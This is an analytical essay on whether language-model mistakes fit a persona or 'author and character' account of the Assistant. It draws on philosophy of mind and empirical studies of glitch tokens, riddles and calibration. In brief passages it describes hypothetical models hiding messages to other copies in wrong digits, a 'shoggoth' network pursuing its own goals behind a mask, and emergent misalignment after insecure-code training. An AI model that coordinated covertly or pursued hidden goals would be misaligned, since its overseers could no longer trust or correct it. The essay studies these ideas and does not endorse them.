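If a defender of the theory can invent a new limit for each new error, no error will count against it. A proposed limit therefore has to predict something besides the error that prompted it, just as a belief attributed to the Assistant after a failed prediction does.

Marks and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that their theory fits any behavior. The theory predicts human-like intentions, with the network's abilities limiting how well the model carries them out. Most of the mistakes fit this prediction. A model that miscounts the r's still offers a plausible count, and one that sends the wrong emoji tries again. Errors that consistently served an aim foreign to the Assistant would not fit, especially if the network could have done better. For example, if the wrong digits in a model's sums turned out to carry messages to other copies of the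 model, weak arithmetic would not explain them well.

Even then, a defender could propose a second character, such as a spy who is playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss this as the "actor" view. On this view, characters would still explain the behaviour, but knowing the Assistant's character would no longer be enough to predict what the system does.

Two observations by Marks and colleagues come close to the third explanation. In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the user's coin land on the side that led to a task the Assistant liked. In another experiment, they gave the model the start of a document, outside any chat, that promised instructions for making anthrax, and the model always changed the subject immediately. A pure text predictor would have continued with the instructions. Neither output looks like the network's best guess at what came next,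 and an inability to predict a fair coin doesn't explain the first result, because the base model usually stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues count these results as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is purely a text predictor, but they note that many other views can explain them.

### Predictions made in advance

A theory that excuses its failures should at least make risky predictions elsewhere. The main evidence that Marks and colleagues offer concerns training. In their account, post-training works like evidence about the Assistant's character:

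*P*(character | replies) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(replies | character)

They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts saying it wants to harm people. A person who slips security holes into code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

In a comment under the post, a reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the theory might have predicted a careless Assistant with no ill will. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

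| Kind of programmer | Before training | Chance of writing such code | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Careless | 4% | 5% | 51% |
| Malicious | 1% | 10% | 25% |

Carelessness remains the most likely explanation, but the probability of malice still rises from 1 to 25 per cent. How much it rises depends on the third column, which nobody has measured for a real network. If malicious programmers were no more likely than average to write such code, that probability wouldn't rise.

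One of the post's three writers replied that the code in the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and pointed to a clearer case. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. It is hard to see how the theory could have predicted the opposite.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is a more direct test, because the theory predicts which of two characters the Assistant should take after. Models trained on stories about opposing pairs of characters behaved like the character more like an assistant. In one version, each of five questions included a sentence forbidding the Assistant to recommend something, and that sentence could trigger the behaviour in the stories. The effect appeared even in the first reply, though less often than in longer conversations. This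 is good evidence that the network draws on characters, but it concerns traits rather than mistakes.

### Same character, different network

Researchers can separate the character's influence from the network's by having several networks play the same characters. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in 214 simulated social networks of 20 to 40 agents. They took the characters from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and gave each agent a short biography and up to five old posts. They then rotated which of several open models played which character, and measured how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explained:

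| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the character |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

With four models, the gap between model and character was even wider on data left out of the calculation. The model explained 32 per cent of the variation, while predictions based on the character were worse than guessing the average. The model could also be identified from wording with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for the character.

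The characters were thin, and the study measured popularity, not errors. Each model also has its own default Assistant, whose style probably shows through in any role it plays, so the model's share isn't evidence of something without a character. Still, anyone who knew only the assigned character would have missed most of what was predictable.

The same design would help show whether a mistake comes from the character or the network. If several networks each played a librarian, a pirate and the ordinary Assistant, a network that can't copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" should fail in all three roles. The claim that there are 38 U.S. states should appear whenever any of the networks plays someone from the 1880s.

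### Other accounts of what is behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the Assistant's character explains, and describe a range of views. The "operating system" view, at one end of the range, holds that the network is a neutral simulator with no more goals than the laws of physics have. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) places their theory in this tradition, describing the model as "a simulator rather than a mind". A neutral simulator can have bugs, but its errors should not serve any purpose of the simulator's own.

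The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at the other end. In this view, the network is an agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could override the character whenever that suited it. Marks and colleagues think the ordinary documents that chat models produce outside a chat are evidence against strong forms of this view, because the models show no coherent goals in them.

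The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training teaches the network a simple way to choose between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the user gets a misleading answer, but no character has lied, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

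*The NaaPS Model for Silicon Sampling* (Simmons, 2025) gives practical advice to social scientists who use language models to simulate survey respondents. Simmons describes a model at several levels: numerical calculations, the algorithms they carry out, token probabilities, the character, and any further character that the first one plays. Simmons calls a simulated character "boundedly realistic" if it behaves enough like the real thing within a certain range of situations. Glitch tokens and strings that defeat a model's training are examples of limits that no one would expect from the character description. When the character fails, Simmons advises researchers to use a lower level to describe, explain or fix the failure.

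Simmons also has a test for when to stay at the level of the character: whether its behaviour holds steady when lower-level details change. A respondent passes if it gives the same answer however the researcher words the question. GPT-3.5 passed on its general position on the Political Compass, but failed on the 23 statements where a new wording reversed its answer. The approach shares a weakness with the author analogy, because a researcher can respond to every failure by redrawing the range within which the character counts as realistic. It is most useful when lower-level details let the researcher predict where the character will fail.

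*The Bleeding Mind* (Adele Lopez, 2025) says that the author's ignorance is only half of the problem, because the author's knowledge can also get into the character. In one example, Alice is about to bake a cake while Bob feels guilty about the omelette he ate that morning. A real Alice would open the fridge expecting eggs. But writers rarely mention a detail that doesn't matter, so a network trained on stories will predict that the omelette matters, and Bob's private thought will affect what it writes for Alice. Lopez suggests that training can make this worse. If developers reward an assistant only when it succeeds, the network may learn to treat every task as possible and invent whatever is missing.

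Lopez presents these ideas as intuitions and notes that developers already train against some of the effects. The ideas still fit several of the stranger cases, such as replies in which Opus 5 wrote the user's part with details from the user's saved memories. They also imply that some errors come from the network using too much of the context, a cause missing from the story about boiling water.

Finally, the Assistant may be the network's model of itself. A network playing John F. Kennedy would soon encounter evidence against the role, such as a request to debug Python. Almost everything in its situation fits the role of an AI assistant, so training should favour the Assistant as a self-description. The author and the character would then be much the same thing, and asking which of them made a mistake would make little sense.

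G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found some support for giving the Assistant a special status. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. The same model, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, then judged whether it had written them. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor of a claim was

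advantage = *H*(Assistant) − *H*(character)

where *H* is the model's average uncertainty about the next token while reading the summary in that role. The pirate tended to claim text that was more predictable to the pirate than to the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 characters, but the Assistant was among the best three choices for seven of the eight most distinctive ones.

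A theory in which the Assistant is just one character among many wouldn't predict this result. But the "Assistant" in the experiment was the model with no role assigned, so the network may have been comparing each text with its default predictions, without representing a self. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model.

### One reply, six accounts

The accounts explain the reply about 3 + 5 differently. The first explanation in the table comes from Marks and colleagues, and the others are inferences from each account.

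| Account | Why the reply began with "No" | What a further test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Author with limits | The network has conflicting ideas of the Assistant | Ruling out trick questions removes the "No" |
| Neutral simulator | "No" often follows such questions in the training text | The bias is stronger for kinds of question that more often have the answer "No" |
| Agent behind a mask | "No" serves a goal of the network | The error is more common where it pays off |
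| Simmons's levels | The question lies outside the range where the character is realistic | Token probabilities explain the "No", and new wording may remove it |
| *The Bleeding Mind* | Nobody writes down so easy a question without a reason, so the network expects a catch | Hints about why someone is asking change the answer |
| Self-model | The Assistant has a habit that its self-description may include | The model predicts its own "No" better than other models do |

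The mask view explains this mistake least well, because it is hard to think of a goal the model would serve by giving a wrong answer and correcting it one sentence later. The author view and *The Bleeding Mind* are hard to tell apart, because both predict that an assurance that the question isn't a trick should help. A better test would give the network a hint that the Assistant can't see. For example, the text could describe the questioner privately planning a trick before the conversation starts. A well-written Assistant would not know about the plan and should answer as before, while on Lopez's account the "No" should become more likely.

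## Human illusions and slips as a precedent

People also do things that their beliefs and goals don't explain. Someone who sets out on a Saturday to visit a friend may drive halfway to the office before noticing. We don't conclude from this that the driver has no beliefs or goals. If a lower-level cause can make a prediction about a person fail without discrediting the description of them as an agent, then an abstraction leak alone might not show that a language model isn't an agent.

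This argument removes an objection but gives no positive reason to describe a model as an agent. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without it. Even if its failures can be explained, an agent description has to predict things that would otherwise be hard to predict.

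### Mistakes that knowledge doesn't prevent

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Psychologists disagree about the cause. One theory is that the visual system treats the fins as signs of depth, like the corner of a room, and enlarges the line that seems farther away.

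The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this illusion in the 1980s to argue that perception is "informationally encapsulated". He meant that perception works from its own inputs and built-in rules and can't draw on what the person believes, whereas reasoning can draw on anything the person knows.

A tokenizer is encapsulated even more strictly. It splits the text before the network runs, so nothing the network has learned can change the split. A model may correctly explain that it reads "strawberry" in pieces, but it will still receive the word that way. Fodor's idea fits the network itself less well, because attention in each layer can bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text.

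The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson demonstrated the Moses illusion by asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. When the question named Nixon instead, people noticed the mistake. A common explanation is that readers check only roughly whether a word fits its context, and Moses, another Old Testament figure, fits well enough.

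Slips of action happen when a person does something other than what they meant to do. Donald Norman described someone who had recently been playing cards and, while counting pages at a copying machine, continued "eight, nine, ten, jack, queen, king". In Norman's account, a practised sequence runs with little supervision once something triggers it, and a similar sequence can take over. James Reason asked 35 people to keep diaries of their slips for two weeks and collected more than 400, a little under one per person per day. People also make slips in speech. Someone who says "queer old dean" for "dear old queen" has swapped two sounds, and the meaning of the words doesn't explain why.

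The counting slip passes the test for an abstraction leak. The person wanted to count pages and knew what comes after ten. The card game explains why they said "jack", and no plausible belief about the pages does. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a weaker precedent. Someone who has never heard of it believes that one line is longer and acts accordingly, so the agent description works once it includes that belief. Dennett allowed for this when he wrote that a false belief may start with an illusion but then develops among many true beliefs. Only the origin of the false belief needs a lower-level explanation.

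### How rational an agent has to be

In Dennett's method, an observer starts by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. The observer then lowers this standard as the facts require.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that no finite creature could be perfectly rational. One way to check whether *n* independent statements are consistent is to go through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. For 100 statements, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which would take a computer checking a billion a second about 40 trillion years. Cherniak instead proposed a standard of minimal rationality, under which an agent must draw some of the sound inferences that would serve its aims and remove some of its inconsistencies, but need not draw every such inference or remove every inconsistency.

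Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objected that perfect rationality is the wrong starting point because it leaves no way to describe ordinary mistakes. An astronaut can see an asteroid through the window and still forget to allow for its gravity. A boy at a lemonade stand can give a customer too little change. Dennett had claimed that when a prediction fails, we first look for missing information or unexpected aims. Stich replied that we would first assume the boy was bad at sums, not that he thought a quarter was worth 23 cents or wanted to cheat. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich notes that experimental psychologists have found much in human reasoning that would have appalled Aristotle.

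Stich found two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" is that beliefs and desires can't coherently describe a person while they are being irrational, so an observer must use the design or physical stance instead. The "soft line" allows for imperfect agents, each with its own weaknesses of memory or inference. Dennett doubted the soft line, and compared a fixed allowance for error to a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves. But he later accepted that people correct the ideal of rationality with generalisations learned from experience. Stich thought the soft line was clearly better, though he wanted to drop the ideal altogether.

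Dennett argued in *True Believers* that in cases of contradictory belief, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, just as a partly melted amplifier may have no accurate wiring diagram. This view fits Claude Haiku 4.5's answer about 3 + 5, which began with "No" and ended by confirming the sum. There may be no fact about what the Assistant believed at the first word, although its beliefs about arithmetic predict most of its other answers.

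### Patterns with exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained how a description can be wrong in places and still capture something real. His example is a picture of 900 dots that alternate between ten black and ten white, to which a program adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then the exceptions usually takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list.

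He made the argument in words, but information theory gives the numbers. If a share *n* of the dots is wrong at random, the exceptions need on average at least

bits = 900 × [−*n* log₂ *n* − (1 − *n*) log₂(1 − *n*)]

plus a small fixed cost for describing the stripes.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, the stripes still save some space. At 50 per cent, they save none.

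Dennett then imagined two people betting on the next dot. Jones predicts from the simple stripes and allows for errors. Brown has found some order in the errors, so he wins more often but works harder on each prediction. Both can make money. Land and Bartolo are in Brown's position with glitch tokens, because they can use a model's weights to predict many of its failures. Someone asking a chatbot about Rwanda is in Jones's position and has little reason to inspect the weights first.

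But an observer can't dismiss every failure as noise. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, and so didn't believe it was loaded. Explanations like this count against the description they are meant to save. The leak test also excludes them, because it allows only plausible changes to the character.

How well a description works overall matters more than any single failure. Lederman and Mahowald hold that beliefs and desires explain behaviour well if they give a much simpler account that is accurate enough across a wide range of possible situations. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that beliefs and desires should connect episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

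Not everyone will accept this defence. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, attribute to Dennett the view that beliefs don't strictly exist, although we can hardly do without talking about them. Fodor thought beliefs are real structures in the brain, partly hidden by errors of performance and observation. On his view, we can excuse a person's slip because there is a real belief behind it. To excuse a model's slip in the same way, researchers would first have to find something similar inside the network.

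### Competence and performance

Linguists draw a related distinction, introduced by Noam Chomsky, between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance and probably knows the right form.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should also distinguish performance from competence when they compare people with machines. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each.

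Two experiments that Firestone describes used altered images of the kind that fool image classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool several networks even after the images passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to include features that also looked like a dog's to people. People who glimpsed these pictures also classified them as dogs.

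Zhou and Firestone tested people on patterns that look meaningless to them but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. A person might describe one as black and white bars on a swirling background, while the network labels it a crossword puzzle. But the network is limited to a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. This is a weak test of agreement, since a person can pick "crossword puzzle" while knowing that the picture isn't one. Forced choices between countries' citizens raised a similar problem for claims about GPT-4o's values. Researchers could test garbled prompts in the same way, by asking people which of a few instructions a prompt stands for.

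Fair comparisons can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. People learned one version of the task from six examples, but the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that this was a real difference in competence, because neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain it.

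Letter counting allows a similar comparison. A person who saw only token numbers would have to remember how each token is spelled, as a model does. When Zheng and colleagues removed this difficulty, most of Llama's errors remained. The remaining errors don't necessarily mean a lack of competence, since Datta and colleagues found that small models can reach the right count and then lose it in their last layers.

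The comparison also has to use people's actual performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an exaggerated idea of human ability. For example, an observer who expects people to choose heads and tails equally often will treat a model's bias toward one of them as peculiar to models, even though people share it.

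### Comparing the failures

The average rate of these errors is not very informative, because an error can be rare overall and still happen almost every time its trigger appears. The Müller-Lyer illusion affects nearly everyone who sees it, but few people see it on a given day. Most users never type a glitch token, but the same token may cause a failure almost every time. Exceptions are a bigger problem for a description when they leave nothing for it to predict, as with the base models whose answers to the census survey were almost evenly split.

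Both people and language models can fail on subjects they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Slips of action are also common in well-practised routines. Similarly, one model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but took "fortawesome" for a game.

Human and model failures differ more in what triggers them. Moses can pass for Noah because the two are similar in meaning, and when people swap sounds in speech, the swaps follow the structure of the words. A language model's token boundaries depend on how often strings occur, and a reader can't tell from a username whether it has its own token.

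Both people and models can notice and correct some of these errors. People often catch a slip of the tongue at once. Anyone who doubts the Müller-Lyer lines can measure them with a ruler, and a model with a code tool can similarly count letters. Haiku corrected its "No" in the next sentence. But GPT-5 repeatedly noticed that it had produced the wrong emoji and then produced another wrong one, and Claude Opus 5 wrote that it was stuck in a loop long after it had drafted a suitable reply. With the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", the network has no letters to check its answer against.

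People can also remember a correction. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will still know next week that they are equal. A model that revises its answer after a correction will usually start the next conversation without that correction, unless the program has a memory feature.

A false belief should affect many actions, while a slip normally affects only one. By this measure, many model failures look like slips. For example, Llama's mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.8 didn't recur with 8.12 and 8.7.

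Other model failures spread because the network reads its own output, as when Claude Code obeyed a message that it had written in the user's name. A person who misspeaks can also get carried away, but usually remembers what they meant to say and doesn't mistake their own words for someone else's orders. These failures differ from human slips more in how they spread than in how strange the first mistake is.

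### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Stich's own theory suggests that much of the difference comes from familiarity. On this theory, when we say what someone believes, we compare their state of mind with one we might be in ourselves. We can therefore describe mistakes we know from our own lives, but we struggle to describe those we can't imagine making.

Stich illustrates this with two employees who fail to prevent an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, has data implying that an operation is dangerous, but only by way of a theorem that nobody has yet proved, so he doesn't stop it. Otto has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes, but he sees the light flash and does nothing. If Otto says he was paying attention and remembered the instruction, but evacuating never occurred to him, nobody will accept the excuse, and we look for a hidden motive instead. ChatGPT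 was more like Otto than Oscar when it answered "182" to a request to repeat " TheNitromeFan", and people look for hidden motives in chatbots too.

If the two kinds of mistake differed only in how familiar they are, the difference should shrink as people use chatbots, and to some extent it does. Many users now expect a chatbot to miscount letters, much as a chess player expects an opponent to forget about a knight after the queen moves. The chess example is Dennett's. He thought such expectations were loose generalisations, and that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up giving a design or physical explanation.

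But people also know human mistakes from making them. Anyone can look at a new drawing to find out whether it is likely to fool other people. They can't check a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" this way, because they still see its letters when they read it. The nearest substitute is a model with the same vocabulary. Finke used one, gpt-oss, to find strings that GPT-5 couldn't repeat.

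## Whether these failures shrink with scale, post-training and reasoning

Several of these failures have become rarer. The leading models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, for example. But glitch tokens still make up more than a tenth of some current vocabularies, and a new failure appeared with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A failure can become rarer because developers have removed its cause, or because something else compensates for a cause that remains. In the second case, the failure may return under unusual conditions.

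Developers have enlarged the networks, added post-training and given models written reasoning and tools. A few researchers have also changed how text enters the network. New models usually combine several of these changes, so it is hard to tell which one helped. The table gives the most plausible effects of each:

| Change | Failures it could remove | Failures it would hide or leave alone |
|---|---|---|
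| Larger network | Gaps in spelling and arithmetic | Glitch tokens, because a token absent from the training text stays untrained at any size |
| More post-training | Some loops and biases | Memorised text, and weak counting behind a well-rehearsed "strawberry" answer |
| Reasoning or tools | Miscounts that come from answering in one pass, and biased coin flips if a program makes the draw | A bias towards familiar text, because the same network writes the reasoning |
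| Different input scheme | Glitch tokens and hidden letters | Letter bias in questionnaires, loops and biased coin flips |

ChatGPT's memorised text is a clear case of hiding, because post-training made the passages harder to extract but left them in the network.

### When the right answer is improbable text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that training on next-word prediction would affect how language models perform even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. One of their tests was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so a strange sentence should be no harder to decode than an ordinary one.

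"Embers of Autoregression" took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a second set, and then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable one. At temperature 0, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences from a simple cipher and 13 per cent of the least probable ones. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97 per cent right for probable sentences and 53 per cent for improbable ones. Spelling was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words.

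The mistakes tended towards likelier text. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | input) ∝ *P*(input | answer) × *P*(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. A network only approximates the first factor, which leaves room for the second. Suppose its decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 1,000 to 1, but "own" is 10,000 times as probable after "a bridge of their". The wrong word then wins by 10 to 1. If better decoding raises the 1,000 to a million, the right word wins by 100 to 1. The bias towards "own" is as strong as before, and a sufficiently improbable word would still bring the error back. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate the two factors separately.)

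GPT-4 also did better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. It could put words in alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time, but in reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending and 80 per cent on descending.

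A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model:

| Task | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher, most probable sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Cipher, least probable sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Acronym from the first letters of words | 76% | 100% |
| Acronym from the second letters of words | 3% | 99.9% |

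o1 made fewer errors overall than GPT-4, and the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. But o1 was no less sensitive to probability on the cipher, where the gap between probable and improbable answers was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

Even on the acronym task, o1 may still have had some difficulty with the rarer version. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length, and o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters. On a harder sorting task, with words that all began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It seems to have compensated for a task's rarity by reasoning longer, and rarity affected its performance again when the longer reasoning wasn't enough.

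McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias might enter while the network writes its reasoning or while it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. As a remedy, they suggest adding a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as a Python interpreter. A ten-line program can decode "owl" as easily as the more common word "own".

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, but related work suggests that models still do better on familiar problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on two sets of probability problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on standard exercises and 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones. Disguising the usual wording of a problem lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent, and adding a misleading hint lowered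 it by up to 34 per cent. People also find counterintuitive problems hard, so the effect of the disguise is better evidence than the low score that some correct answers depended on recognising the problem. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly disguised the spelling in puzzles from linguistics competitions and concluded that prior knowledge often inflates models' scores.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures a model's bias more directly by removing the evidence. It gives small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asks which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Because the letters encode nothing, every shift is equally plausible, so if a model consistently chooses some shifts more often, the tendency comes from the model.

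Reasoning also doesn't seem to stop a model's earlier errors from leading to later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) scored long answers piece by piece. On most tasks, the more mistakes a model had already made, the less likely it was to get the next piece right. Reasoning models were much more accurate but showed the same pattern. Part of this pattern may come from difficulty, since a hard problem causes errors both early and late. Researchers could test whether early errors themselves cause later ones by inserting errors into otherwise correct answers.

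### The answer to a different riddle

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday, but models often treat it as a trick question anyway.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave six riddles each to 100 people. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

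| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memory was the cause, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. When a model could reproduce more of a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). A simple lack of ability would not produce these opposite effects.

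The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably read most of the riddles. Someone who knew the cowboy riddle by heart might also say "the horse" before noticing the change, much as people answer the question about Moses and the ark without noticing that it should say Noah. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles before showing them the altered ones.

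Newer models can do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops between original and altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. But Claude Opus 4.6 also had one of the largest drops, so a generally strong model can still have this problem.

All nine models answered with reasoning switched off, and it isn't clear how much reasoning would have helped. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, but with rabbits that are "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested subtle changes to 158 problems. Scores often fell by more than half, and by more than 60 per cent for strong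 reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A prompt intended to rule out typing errors helped somewhat but generally lowered scores on the original problems.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 percentage points in one category and lowered Claude Opus's by 20. Judging by the percentages, each category seems to have about 15 questions, so these changes may amount to two questions gained and three lost. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a personal project from May, tested versions of GPT and Claude up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on 94 short prompts, including some altered riddles. Only a handful of the prompts still distinguished the models.

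How researchers choose puzzles can exaggerate the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used famous puzzles that people had rewritten to be trivial, with instructions to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer. Such a collection is useful for studying the failure but is weak evidence of how common it is.

Sometimes the supposed mistake is a reasonable reading of the question. A 2024 study from Apple added an irrelevant remark to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly written remarks and found a similar drop. But many of the remarks could have been relevant to the answer. One was that the items had been on sale for €12 each the month before, which gives the solver two possible prices. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 remarks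 as irrelevant, and on those questions the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by at most two percentage points.

Better training can't explain why most of GPT-4o's failure went away, because Apple had tested the same model on different questions. The new study also has limits, since GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent of the remarks while a second model kept 36, and 117 questions are too few to detect a small drop. Still, a helpful person would also assume that a remark in a maths problem was there for a reason, so the character description fits most of these errors.

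Hasty reading explains the riddle errors less well. A hasty reader might miss that Friday had become Monday, but the reasoning model noticed that the rabbits were infertile and explained it away. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes on altered riddles to the network's limits. The memory effect supports their view, because errors on one text can be predicted from how well the network recalls another.

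### Confidence after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. A model that is always certain but right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 0.3.

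Pre-training encourages good calibration because it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, the answer to a question is A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent. If it gives A a probability of *q*, its average score is

0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

which is highest at *q* = 0.7. Reinforcement learning often rewards only correct answers, and the average reward is then

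0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This is highest at *q* = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. The model will then be right as often as possible, but its probabilities will no longer show any uncertainty. OpenAI reported this kind of change in GPT-4 in 2023. The base model was well calibrated on exam questions, and the post-trained version was less so.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained directly for success with models trained on log-probabilities. Those trained for success gave sharper probabilities and were more often confidently wrong, while those trained on log-probabilities reached good success rates and still gave some probability to every plausible answer. The paper measured this with perplexity, which heavily penalises confident mistakes but isn't the same as calibration error. The result still suggests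 that whether post-training harms calibration depends on the choice of reward.

Poor calibration makes a model's failures harder to notice. A careful person often hesitates before giving a wrong answer, but a model trained only for success may assign 99 per cent probability to one. An observer who treats that confidence like a person's will trust the model too much. Written reasoning makes the probability of the final token even less useful as a measure of uncertainty, because that token is nearly certain once the reasoning has settled on an answer. Comparing answers from several separate runs gives a better estimate of the model's uncertainty.

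### Models that read bytes

Another way to deal with the tokenizer is to remove it and give the model text as bytes, the form in which computers store it. A byte has only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte, so "strawberry" takes ten. The *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, a bibliography kept by the writer Gwern, lists byte-level models from ByT5 in 2021 to EvaByte and H-Net in 2025.

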